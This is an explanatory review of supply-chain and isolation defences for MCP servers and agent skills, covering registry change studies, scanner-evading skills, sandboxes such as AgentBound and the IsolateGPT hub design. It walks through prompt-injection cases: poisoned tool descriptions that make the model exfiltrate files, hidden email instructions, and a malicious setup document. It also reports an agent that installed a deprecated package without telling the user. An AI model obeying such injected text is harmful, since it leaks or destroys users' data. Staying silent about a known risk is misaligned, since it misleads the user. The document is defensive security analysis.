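### How often registry entries change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often developers change their entries in the official MCP Registry. It used a snapshot from August 2026 covering all 21,643 servers and their 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared the description, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote servers in each version with those in the next.

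| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change on the three points | 51.1% |
| At least one "silent" change | 40.6% |
| Description edited | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to another hostname | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Kraishan counts a change as silent when the entry's identifiers stay the same but its wording or destination changes, so even correcting a spelling mistake in the description qualifies. For about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes, the description had been edited.

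The 370 servers that moved to another hostname deserve more attention, because a user's data may now go somewhere else under the same name. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves were malicious and thinks most were routine. A developer might start on a hosting company's free address and later buy a domain. But a takeover would look the same in the registry as a routine move. Kraishan suggests that registries treat a new hostname as a major change that requires the user's consent again. Existing users will be switched to the new hostname only if their host application looks the server up again instead of using a saved address.

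Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, from late April to late July 2026. Among 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kraishan's 51.1%, which leaves out every server with only one version. The servers that changed in Kraishan's census made up 21% of the whole registry, close to the 25% in Bharti's data. The match is partly luck, since Bharti counted a change to any field over three months and Kraishan counted changes to three fields over eleven months.

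Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries Bharti tracked had changed, and only 3.3% had a new description. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day, which would add up to 36% in a month if a different set of servers changed each time. The monthly figure was lower because mostly the same servers changed repeatedly, with the busiest 5% producing 61% of all changes.

New servers change most often. Among the servers Bharti could follow for ten weeks, changes fell from about 20 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 7 in the tenth. Kraishan found that half of the servers that changed did so within a day. Developers probably publish an entry, see a mistake and fix it. Kraishan concludes that a typical user's review at installation describes a server that has already changed, but that would apply only to people who install a server on the day it appears.

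Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding in Kraishan's code scan. The comparison did not adjust for the amount of code, which strongly predicted findings. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's alarms by hand, only 56% were correct. Frequent changes may be a reason to look at a server more closely, but they are weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

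Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner of registry descriptions, and so has an interest in arguing for repeated scanning. In July 2026, 747 of the scanner's 18,543 published verdicts (4.0%) concerned text that was no longer in the registry. About half of those were already out of date when issued, because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. Outsiders can't check these counts, although Bharti has released the data behind the rates of change.

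In the released data, rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti instead proposes rescanning a description as soon as its hash changes, which would take about 39 scans a day, and rescanning the whole registry at regular intervals. A weekly pass would take about 2,700 scans a day.

Neither study covers tool definitions (the names, descriptions and parameters that a server sends to the host), which are the text that matters most for prompt injection. The registry does not store them, and it limits its own descriptions to 100 characters. A developer could rewrite every tool description without changing the registry entry, and both studies would count the server as stable.

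### A linked page that changed after the scan

The Hacker News (2026) reported an experiment in which AIR, a security company, changed what a skill did without editing its files. The skill's stated purpose was to build landing pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. Its only setup instruction was to follow the documentation at a web address that AIR owned.

At first the address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, examined the skill's files and marked it safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same method to read files.

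AIR also made the skill look reputable by persuading the maintainers of a skill collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars to include it, so the skill appeared with the collection's stars. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers.

Sources other than AIR also support the existence of the weakness. Trail of Bits, another security company, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and Anthropic's documentation warns that pages fetched by a skill can change after someone has vetted it. AIR, which was preparing to launch its own skill marketplace, says the skill in its experiment reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, but nobody has confirmed either claim. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the number but attributes it to AIR, so this second news report is not independent confirmation.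 The figure also counts agents rather than people, and one person can run several.

Pinning the skill would not have helped. Its files were the same before and after the switch, so their hash would still have matched. A registry could require developers to put all instructions inside the package, where a scanner can read them and a hash can cover them. A host could also record the hash of a linked page at review and stop the skill if the page changes, but documentation often changes for good reasons, so this would interrupt many legitimate skills.

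### Copied skills that became malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack in which the skill's own files changed. Zenity sells security products for AI agents. In early July 2026, an attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name like that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole Paperclip project into it, including its skills.

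The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a directory run by Vercel, on 5 July, when they were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, after the skills had gathered installs for six days, the attacker added a setup document with instructions to fetch and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The skills were on the directory's trending list that same day. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent would open the setup document only when it needed to install Paperclip.

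They remained available for about three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The attacker had also uploaded two packages to PyPI in July, and other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the second in under one. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference suggests that far more people were checking PyPI for malware than were checking the skill directory.

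The removals, archived copies of the trending list and public malware reports on the PyPI packages all support Zenity's account. Zenity acknowledges that the number of victims is unknown. The skills' counters showed more than 1.7 million installs in total, but they counted installs rather than users, and a person who installed several skills from the same repository was counted once for each. Some installs came before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Later installs caused harm only if the agent opened the setup document and followed it, or if the user ran the attacker's altered copy of Paperclip.

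Unlike in AIR's experiment, pinning would have protected some people here. Anyone who had pinned a skill to its 5 July version would have kept the clean copy, but someone who first installed it on 12 July would have pinned the malicious one.

### Hashes, signatures and signed tool definitions

Pinning relies on hashes. Changing one character of a file gives it a completely different hash, so a program can save the hash of an approved file and later tell whether the file has changed without keeping a full copy.

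mcpseal, a small tool with a paid version for organisations, applies this to tool definitions. During setup it hashes every tool that the user's MCP servers offer and saves the results. It then passes messages between the host and the servers. Each time a server sends a definition, mcpseal hashes it again and compares the result with the saved one. A matching definition goes through. If the hashes differ, mcpseal blocks the definition and shows the old and new descriptions.

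mcpguards' *mcp-lock* does the same for code. It records the exact version and hash of each server's npm package and reports a failure if anything changes, but it can't lock packages from PyPI. The two tools protect different parts. mcpseal would miss new code behind an unchanged definition, while mcp-lock would miss new text that a server downloads after it starts.

A hash shows that something has changed but not who changed it. Signatures can add that information. Gaire and colleagues list the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) among the emerging defences for MCP. According to the summary by Kan and colleagues, it combines signed tool definitions with version tracking and checks on the resources a tool uses. Signed definitions generally work like this:

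1. The developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. The developer writes the tool's definition, which includes its name, description, parameters, version number and any permissions it needs. Software hashes the definition and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
3. The host receives the definition and the signature and checks them against the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the definition since the developer signed it. The host also needs a trustworthy source for the key, such as a registry that has verified the developer.
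4. The user approves the tool. The host saves the definition's hash, its version, its permissions and the developer's key.
5. On each later connection, the host checks the signature again and compares the definition with the saved record.
6. If the definition, the version or the permissions have changed and the signature is valid, the host asks for approval again. If the signature is invalid, the host refuses the tool.

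The table applies these steps to five situations.

| What has happened | Signature | Same as the approved definition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | Yes | The tool runs. |
| The developer edits the description | Valid | No | The host asks again. |
| A stranger without the key edits it | Invalid | No | The host refuses. |
| A thief with the developer's key edits it | Valid | No | The host asks again, as it would for a routine update. |
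| The developer makes the code malicious and leaves the definition alone | Valid | Yes | The tool runs. |

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text and that nobody has altered it since, but the text may still be harmful. Expedia could have signed the text in which it claimed every travel question, and the signature would have been valid. The attacker who copied Paperclip could have signed both the clean skills and the malicious ones with the same key, and a host would have seen two valid releases from one publisher.

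Signing the code as well as the definition would let the host detect the change described in the table's last row, at least for local tools. The host could then ask for approval, but someone would still have to judge whether the new code was safe.

How often a host would ask the user for approval again depends on what it compares with the approved version. At the rates Bharti measured, a user with ten MCP servers would see a registry entry change about once a month and a description change about once every three months. Tool definitions may well change more often, because they are longer and developers revise them along with the code. A host could ask less often by letting minor code updates through automatically, but an attacker chooses the version number and can label any update minor.

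### Why a client can't pin a remote server's code

The host needs a copy of a program to hash it, but a remote server sends only replies, and its program stays on the operator's machines. The operator could publish the source code and its hash, but the host could not tell whether that code produced the replies. If the server reported its own hash, a malicious server could report the hash of the honest version.

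The host can still pin what it receives. It can save the tool definitions and refuse changed ones, as mcpseal does. It can also remember the server's hostname from the first connection and warn the user if the hostname changes, which Kraishan recommends. Neither measure would reveal that an operator had started copying users' documents into another database, because the hostname, the definitions and the answers could all stay the same.

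Some processors can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, and a client can check that statement against published code. This works only if the operator runs the service on such hardware and lets others examine the source. Otherwise, a user who wants code that doesn't change has to run the server locally, where they can pin the version but have to update it themselves.

### Dependencies that change under a fixed version

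Pinning a local server to an exact version doesn't necessarily stop its code from changing either, because its dependencies can still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that Corelight, which sells network-monitoring products, found this with an MCP server in its own lab. The server was set to run a single fixed release, but over five weeks, with its settings untouched, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one for cryptography and the MCP developer kit itself.

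The cause was the launcher, the program that started the server. The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each dependency, but the launcher ignored it and used the package's general requirements instead. Such requirements often allow a range of versions, so each time the launcher rebuilt the installation, it selected from the versions then available on PyPI.

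Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?*, a blog post from a company that sells code scanning, explains that a good lock file also covers the dependencies of dependencies. Only some lock file formats include hashes. Without hashes, a lock file fixes the version number but can't show whether the contents of that version have changed.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or whenever someone installed or rebuilt the server. Kraishan's code scan flagged unpinned dependencies in only about 3% of servers, but it searched for dependencies with no version limit, whereas Corelight counted any recommended installation that could bring in new code. Corelight's 35 servers were also not a random sample.

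Most changes after approval are harmless, and some are merely annoying. Nawrocki and Dressler (2025) dealt with one case in an online forum for Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A Lean MCP server had stopped working because its launcher kept updating the MCP developer kit. Dressler released a fix that changed the requirement from "this version or newer" to one exact version.

The same mechanism can deliver malware. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 popular npm packages, including debug and chalk. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that the official MCP developer kit for TypeScript relied on the affected packages indirectly, so a developer could have written an MCP server that depended on them without choosing any of them. Stacklok, which sells software for running MCP servers, says a significant percentage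 of npm-based servers were at risk, meaning they could have installed a malicious version, whether or not they did.

MCP servers often hold powerful credentials, so a bad dependency can do more damage. In one week, the servers on Corelight's workstation connected more than 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems. A malicious package inside one of the servers would have had the same access.

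### Frozen code and missed security fixes

Corelight also tested version pinning by fixing five servers to exact source versions, installing each one once from a lock file with hashes, and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the host started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

However, the frozen code soon became outdated. On one server, 40 packages, some of them important for security, were older than the versions a fresh installation would have fetched.

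Someone therefore has to decide when to update each pinned version. James Lagermann, who ran the Corelight tests, says the servers he maintains are checked for known vulnerabilities every night and updated the next morning if necessary. In December 2025, Docker described a similar process for its catalogue of MCP servers. Docker pins each server it builds to one exact source version. When someone proposes a newer version, AI coding agents examine the changes and flag risky ones, and a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that text hidden in the code could manipulate the reviewing agents through prompt injection.

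A short delay before each update can also help, because researchers find many malicious packages quickly. A one-day delay would have avoided both of the fake Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages, but not the skills, which stayed up for three weeks. Delays also leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for longer, so an operator might delay routine updates but install security fixes immediately.

None of this helps once a developer has stopped releasing fixes. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research into abandoned MCP servers by Glow Labs, part of a security company. In one example, a coding agent that had to connect to GitHub installed an old Anthropic reference server whose repository is closed to further work, even though GitHub maintains its own MCP server.

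In 98% of the sessions Glow studied, the agent apparently took the old server's name from the model's training data. Glow included only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens. The packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, which suggests that they are still in regular use, although the number of downloads is not the number of people using them.

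Glow found four serious vulnerabilities in these servers. The worst was in a server that controls a web browser. A prompt injection could make that server run any program on the user's computer, even though the user had approved only browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the code in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaw.

A server that no longer has a maintainer would pass every hash check, because nothing in its own package changes any more. Removing the pin wouldn't help, because there is no newer version to install. The user needs a different server, and the host or installer has to detect that the old one is unmaintained rather than rely on the model to do so. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm, saw a notice that its developers had deprecated it, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

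## Sandboxing the code that an integration runs

A sandbox limits what an integration's code can reach while it runs. The unpatched flaw that Glow Labs found in an abandoned browser server, for example, would do much less damage if the operating system blocked the server from reaching the user's documents and unfamiliar network addresses. Unlike the isolation in a scanner's test, a sandbox stays in place during everyday use, and it blocks most bad behaviour without anyone having to decide beforehand whether the developer meant harm.

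### How the operating system enforces a boundary

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which grants or refuses it. The kernel normally bases this decision largely on which user started the program, so a weather tool running under a developer's account can read the developer's private keys. A sandbox adds stricter rules for one program.

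File rules list the folders a program may read and the ones it may change. A container, such as one made with Docker, goes further by giving the program its own view of the file system, limited to the folders that someone has attached, or mounted. A mount can be read-only. Network rules are usually an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. Process rules can hide other running programs from the sandboxed program. They also apply the same limits to anything it starts, so that a script can't escape them by launching a second script.

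Credentials need their own rules because they are often stored in ordinary places. The SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines are files, and many programs receive access keys through environment variables, which are named values passed to a program at launch. A sandbox can hide the key files and pass on only the variables the program needs.

A sandbox needs both file and network restrictions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network restrictions, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file restrictions, it could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

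These boundaries can fail too. A container shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, so a flaw in the kernel or in Docker could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

### Where the boundary goes

A sandbox can surround the whole agent or a single local MCP server. Alternatively, the integration's code can run on its developer's machine and never reach the user's computer.

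| Placement | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Around the whole agent | The agent's built-in tools, skill scripts and local MCP servers | Every component gets the combined access that all of them need |
| Around each local MCP server | One server, with rules that fit its task | Somebody must write rules for each server, and the agent's own tools stay outside |
| On the developer's remote machine | The integration's code can't open files on the user's computer | The user can't inspect or restrict what happens to data sent there |

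The first two placements work well together. If one server needs the user's code and another needs the web, a single boundary around the agent has to permit both, so the server that needs the web could, if malicious, read the code and send it out. Separate boundaries around the servers would give each one only the access it needs.

Remote hosting protects the user's computer but sends the data to machines the user doesn't control. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security checked 5,095 hostnames of MCP servers and found that nearly 16% led to machines outside the United States. A company that must keep its records in one country could break that rule through an agent without noticing, though a foreign address is not a sign of bad intent. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends running servers locally where possible and adding sandboxes from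 outside the protocol, which has no means of isolating services from one another.

A skill is harder to isolate than an MCP server, which is a separate process that the host can start inside a container. A skill's script usually runs because the agent has read an instruction and typed a command, just as it would to run the user's own tests. The script runs under the same account as the agent's other commands, with the same files, environment variables and network access, and the operating system can't distinguish a command that came from a third-party skill. A host could record which skill led to each command and apply different rules, but the model may combine a skill's instructions with the user's request, so the origin of a command isn't always clear.

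### What two coding agents put inside the sandbox

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user switches it on and chooses which files and network domains commands can reach. The sandbox covers every shell command and any process the command starts, so it also covers a skill's script if the agent runs it with a shell command.

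Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands but not file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points), according to Anthropic, and on native Windows shell commands run without a sandbox too. Turning on the sandbox therefore doesn't restrict a local MCP server that the user installs. To sandbox the server as well, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container or in its sandbox runtime, a separate program that uses the isolation features built into macOS and Linux.

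In October 2025, Anthropic described default file rules that let sandboxed commands read most of the computer, apart from certain blocked directories, but write only to the current folder and its subfolders. A script under these rules can't overwrite documents elsewhere, but it may be able to read a secret key, and the network rules would then have to stop it from sending the key away. Users who keep keys in ordinary folders need to block access to those folders themselves.

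Freeact, a gradion-ai agent that works by writing and running Python code, also leaves MCP servers outside its code sandbox, since they run as separate processes. Users can sandbox each local server separately with the sandbox runtime that Anthropic released. Freeact's sample settings for macOS let code write to the working folder and two support folders and reach one extra domain. They also prevent code from reading or changing the settings file, so it can't loosen its own limits.

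Both agents therefore leave MCP servers outside their sandboxes unless the user takes another step. The protocol doesn't sandbox them either. A host usually exchanges messages with a local server through standard input and output (stdio). Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that this connection "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once the host has started it. Anyone who wants to restrict the server's privileges has to do so separately.

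### AgentBound, from manifest to container

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, describe a system that puts a separate boundary around each local MCP server. Its permissions follow the model of Android, where an app declares the kinds of access it needs and the phone enforces the declaration. AgentBound works as follows:

1. The server's developer supplies a manifest, which contains a short description of the server and a list of general capabilities. There are 18 to choose from, including reading files, making outgoing connections, running other programs and using the camera.
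2. When the agent launches the server, it turns these into specific permissions. "Reading files" becomes a particular folder, and "outgoing connections" becomes a particular address.
3. The user approves the specific permissions. If the agent requests one that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the launch.
4. AgentBound creates a Docker container with no privileges, then adds the approved folders, environment variables and network destinations.
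5. The server runs inside the container without any changes to its code.

In the researchers' example, an agent writes documentation for a software project, using one MCP server to handle files and another to fetch web pages. The user lets the file server read the code folder and write only to the README, where the documentation will go. The web-fetching server may contact only the site that documents the software the project uses.

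Suppose an attacker then poisons a tool description with an instruction to blank every file the model reads and send the contents to the attacker's address. The model reads a code file, which puts the contents in its context, and follows the instruction. It calls the file server to overwrite the code, but the folder is read-only, so the write fails. It then calls the web server with the attacker's address and the file's contents, but the container's firewall blocks the connection, which keeps the code private.

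AgentBound leaves the network open while the container downloads and installs the server's package. It then looks up the IP addresses of the permitted sites and blocks all others. A malicious installation script would run before the block, probably with the mounted folders already accessible. The researchers didn't test such a script. Installing the package in an empty container first would be safer. Blocking by IP address is also imprecise, because large hosting companies serve many websites from the same address, so permitting one site may permit others.

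### How accurate the manifests were

Few developers would write manifests for a new system by hand, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. For each server, GPT-5-mini read the code and documentation and produced five drafts, which GPT-5 merged into one. The researchers did this for 296 of the 300 most-starred servers listed on PulseMCP (the other four could not be downloaded intact). They then repeated the process with Android's permission list to check whether their 18 capabilities had missed anything, and found no gaps. The two runs cost $99.25 in total.

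In the generated manifests, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed to read environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files. At least 57% therefore needed both file and network access, which is all a malicious server needs to steal files. A list of general capabilities would not separate most honest servers from malicious ones, so nearly all the protection comes from the specific folder and address that the user approves.

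The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on few answers. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for checking, and 74% of them got no reply. The percentages given for the rest work out to 17 accepted, 4 rejected and 4 still under discussion. Excluding those under discussion, 17 out of 21 is 81%. Developers who reply may also differ from those who don't. The developers who objected had sensible reasons. One said that a server that only calls web services had no need to read files, and another wanted access limited to the exact environment variables the server used, which AgentBound does at launch.

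Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed with them on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96.4%. That rate is inflated because hardly any server needs Bluetooth or a camera, and leaving them out counts as agreement. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. By the paper's count, most of the 29 differences were capabilities that the generator had omitted, but its precision and recall figures imply that most were unnecessary additions. The distinction matters because a missing capability stops a server from working, whereas an unnecessary one gives it access it could misuse.

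### Which attacks the container stopped

The first test used a server written for the experiment that tried to steal an SSH key. It succeeded when it ran normally. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it, and with file rules in place as well, it couldn't read the key.

In a test of 14 harmful or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight and some of the attacks in a ninth, which combined several. The blocked attacks tried to contact a new address, read files outside the approved folders or run shell commands. In one case, a copy of a Google Maps server secretly switched to a different host partway through, and the container blocked the connection.

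Five attacks succeeded because they did nothing the sandbox blocked. In one, the description of a time-telling tool contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another server's tool. The payment tool still contacted its usual service, but with a different recipient. Another attack exploited a flaw in how a server handled queries to a database it was meant to access. Two more only injected text into the model's context, and the fifth exploited a flaw that didn't involve files, programs or the network.

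These results also depend on where the manifests came from. For the four servers in the first collection, the researchers used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions. This fairly tests what happens when someone tampers with a known server, but a malicious developer would write the manifest too. A thief who publishes a backup tool can truthfully declare that it reads files and makes outgoing connections, and can name their own server as the backup destination. AgentBound would then block the theft only if the user recognised that the address was wrong. It therefore protects better against servers that change after approval than against servers that were malicious from the start.

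The container slowed servers only slightly. It added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to startup, depending on the server and the computer. After that, reading or writing a file, reading a variable or fetching a page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. A single response from a language model takes far longer than either delay. The startup times exclude downloading and installing the server's package, so a first launch would take longer.

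### Harm that stays inside the permitted limits

The documentation example is safe partly because the attacker asked for a forbidden address. A different instruction could have the model put the stolen code into a request to the permitted documentation site. The attacker would gain little if only the site's owner could see the request. But agents often need sites where anyone can post and read, and permitting one gives an attacker somewhere to collect the data.

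In an early 2025 incident on GitHub, which *MCP-38* cites as a case where isolation didn't help, attackers placed malicious text in public repositories. An assistant read the text and then leaked data from the user's private repositories with a tool it was authorised to use. The NSA explains that the GitHub server could read private repositories and write to public ones. All of that traffic could go to GitHub, which any allowlist for a GitHub tool has to include, so a narrower allowlist can't fix the problem. An access token limited to one repository might.

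Harmful edits can also stay within the limits. The file server in the example is allowed to write to the README, so a poisoned description could lead the model to add a false installation step that directs readers to malware. A coding agent usually also needs to change the code, and a bad line there may run weeks later on a colleague's computer or a company's servers, where the original sandbox doesn't apply. In its comparison of sandboxes for Claude Code, Anthropic warns that any setup with network access can leak what the agent can read, and that any setup with a writable project folder can damage the project. Developers can catch some of these edits by comparing the changed files with the previous version before running them.

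Sandbox owners can reduce both risks by permitting less. A tool that fetches pages from a documentation site doesn't need to submit forms to it, and a tool that updates the README doesn't need to touch installation scripts. But stricter rules also break more legitimate work, and people who are blocked too often tend to loosen the rules or turn the sandbox off. Even strict rules don't prevent text from one integration from influencing how the model uses another, which is how the problem in the documentation example began.

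### The dispute over commands in the MCP kits

Someone also has to decide which programs a host may start as local servers. In April 2026, Ox Security and Anthropic publicly disagreed about who should make that decision.

Most developers build on official software kits that handle MCP's messages. To connect to a local server over stdio, the developer's program gives the kit a command, and the kit runs it, whatever it is. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after running the command.

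Running the command is harmless when a developer wrote it into the program, but dangerous when it comes from somebody else, for example through a settings page on a website that runs agents for its customers. Ox Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the design a "critical, systemic" vulnerability. Ox ran commands on six live platforms and reported problems in more than 30 projects. It published a list of ten vulnerabilities and marked three as patched.

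Ox argues that the kits should restrict the command, because one change there would protect every product built on them, and thousands of developers can't all be expected to check their input correctly. In its technical account, Ox suggests that developers let users choose only from a fixed list of commands. Failing that, the kit could require an explicit setting before it runs arbitrary commands, which would at least alert developers to the risk.

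Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design. According to Ox, Anthropic considers the stdio method a secure default and holds developers who use the kits responsible for checking any outside input. Much of what is publicly known about Anthropic's reasoning comes from Ox. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic did update its security guidance to recommend caution. The strongest technical argument for Anthropic's position, described in the article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* (May 2026), is that filtering commands in the kit would either break the connection method or push the harmful part into another layer.

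One of Ox's tests supports that argument. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already accepted only certain commands and removed special characters. Ox bypassed these checks by using a permitted program's option for running other commands. A kit that checked only program names would fail in the same way, since the usual launchers for MCP servers exist to run other people's code. Allowing only exact commands, including their options, would be much stronger, but hosts that let users add any server couldn't work that way.

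Ox says the problem it found affects a supply chain with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Ox sells products that detect the problem, and these totals are a poor guide to how many installations an attacker could use, because the attacker also needs a way to supply the command. Ox lists Claude Code, Cursor and several other coding tools as vulnerable, but its attack worked without any action from the user only in Windsurf. Windsurf's agent could edit the file that lists MCP servers, so a prompt injection could add an entry, which Windsurf then launched. A rule against writing to that file, like the one protecting Freeact's sandbox settings, would have blocked this route without any change to the kit.

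Anthropic's position is reasonable for a desktop program whose user deliberately installs a local server, because the user asked to start a program, but it is weaker for websites that accept settings from strangers. Passing a stranger's text to a command is a well-known mistake, and the website's developer is responsible for it. But when dozens of projects make that mistake with the same kit, the kit's design has probably contributed. The explicit setting that Ox proposed would take little effort and leave ordinary use almost unchanged.

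The decision no longer rests with Anthropic alone. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. The MCP project has since listed the isolation of stdio processes among the concerns of its transport working group, but its security policy still leaves isolation to whoever runs the server. Ox also advises companies to run MCP services in a sandbox, which would limit the damage from a harmful command regardless of who should have blocked it.

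## Keeping integrations apart inside the model's context

A sandbox around each local server stops its code from opening another server's files, but the host still passes every server's text to the same model. Several research groups have designed hosts that try to keep each integration's text from influencing decisions about the others.

### Separate programs with a shared model

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with two ride-hailing apps that the researchers wrote, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Three of the five researchers had also carried out the ChatGPT plugin study. When the user asked for the cheaper ride, the model followed an instruction in Quick Ride's text to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. Metro Hail had returned the correct fare, and its code and memory were unaltered. The model changed the fare while writing its answer because it had read both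 apps' text, so running the apps on separate machines would not have prevented the error.

Honest developers can cause the same kind of interference. The AMZPRO plugin did this with its instruction to reply in English. Wu and colleagues installed a fiction-writing app and a symptom-diagnosis app together, each with emphatic instructions about how to answer. When the user reported fatigue and pain, the model tried to follow both sets of instructions and mixed its diagnosis with a story about a mysterious entity called Fatigue.

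Wu and colleagues compare this situation to the history of web browsers. Browsers first relied on rules about which site could access which data. When those proved inadequate, browser makers added sandboxes and separate processes. The most recent example is Chrome's Site Isolation, which runs pages from different sites in different processes, so an attacker who takes over one page's process should find no other site's data there. Pages can still send each other messages, but code written by the receiving site's developers determines what a message can do. For example, if a bank's page expects a number, an advertiser's page can't start a transfer by sending it a sentence.

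Isolating integrations on an AI platform differs from isolating websites because no fixed code limits what a message can lead a language model to do. Integrations also tend to need more from each other than websites do. A travel app may need dates from a calendar and a name that the user mentioned last week, so the host can't simply cut it off from everything else. The host has to keep each integration's text in a separate model context, then let the integrations cooperate without passing instructions between them.

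### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

IsolateGPT has a hub, which handles the user's requests, and a separate spoke for each app. Each spoke is a process with its own language model instance and its own memory of the user's interactions with that app. Spokes can send messages only to the hub. The operators that pass these messages are ordinary programs without a language model, so prompt injection can't change how they work.

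One of the paper's examples is a request to email John Doe a file called annual_report.pdf from the user's cloud drive.

1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps. It chooses the email app to lead the task and the cloud drive to assist.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any stored data it needs.
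3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. It has a list of functions that apps can offer, but it can't see which apps the user has installed.
4. The email spoke's operator asks the hub for help with retrieving a file. The hub selects the cloud drive and returns the formats for a request and a reply.
5. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub relays it to the cloud drive's spoke.
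6. The cloud drive's spoke fetches the file and replies in the agreed format. The hub passes the reply back.
7. The email spoke attaches the file, and the user confirms the email before it goes out.

Steps 4, 5 and 6 each require the user's consent, although users can save their choices for later requests.

The fixed formats let operators discard malformed messages automatically. They protect well when a message contains only a date or a whole number, because neither leaves room for an instruction. But many messages have to include free text, and no program can reliably tell whether it contains a malicious instruction. In those cases the hub relies on the user. It also adds a warning if the requested cooperation wasn't in its own plan.

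Wu and colleagues tested the email example by sending the user a message with hidden instructions to take a sensitive document from the cloud drive, email it to the attacker and delete both emails. On VanillaGPT, a version they built without isolation, the model carried out every step. On IsolateGPT, the attack failed because the email spoke could not reach the cloud drive without the user's consent. Even if the user had given the two apps standing permission to cooperate, the outgoing email would still have needed confirmation.

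IsolateGPT isn't designed to prevent attacks that stay within one app, so a malicious message could still hijack the email spoke and misuse whatever is in the mailbox.

### IsolateGPT's attack and performance tests

In a larger test, Wu and colleagues ran 1,054 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark and added 544 in which an app tried to steal data stored by the host. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the 1,598 attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% (about 121) led to a permission request, each with a warning. How many of these would have succeeded depends on how people respond to such warnings, which the attack tests did not measure.

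Isolation did not reduce the quality of the answers. On 103 ordinary requests, the versions with and without isolation both answered every request that needed one app or several independent apps, and both got 95% right when apps had to exchange data. IsolateGPT, the isolated version, was slower, particularly when a request used several apps.

| Type of request | Requests | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
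|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

The paper emphasises that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the requests. But 42 of the 103 requests used no app, and the average time roughly doubled when a request needed several. The researchers granted every permission automatically, so the times leave out the seconds a person would spend reading each permission prompt. On a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Some of this overhead is avoidable, since the prototype started every spoke from scratch each time.

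### Steering the planner

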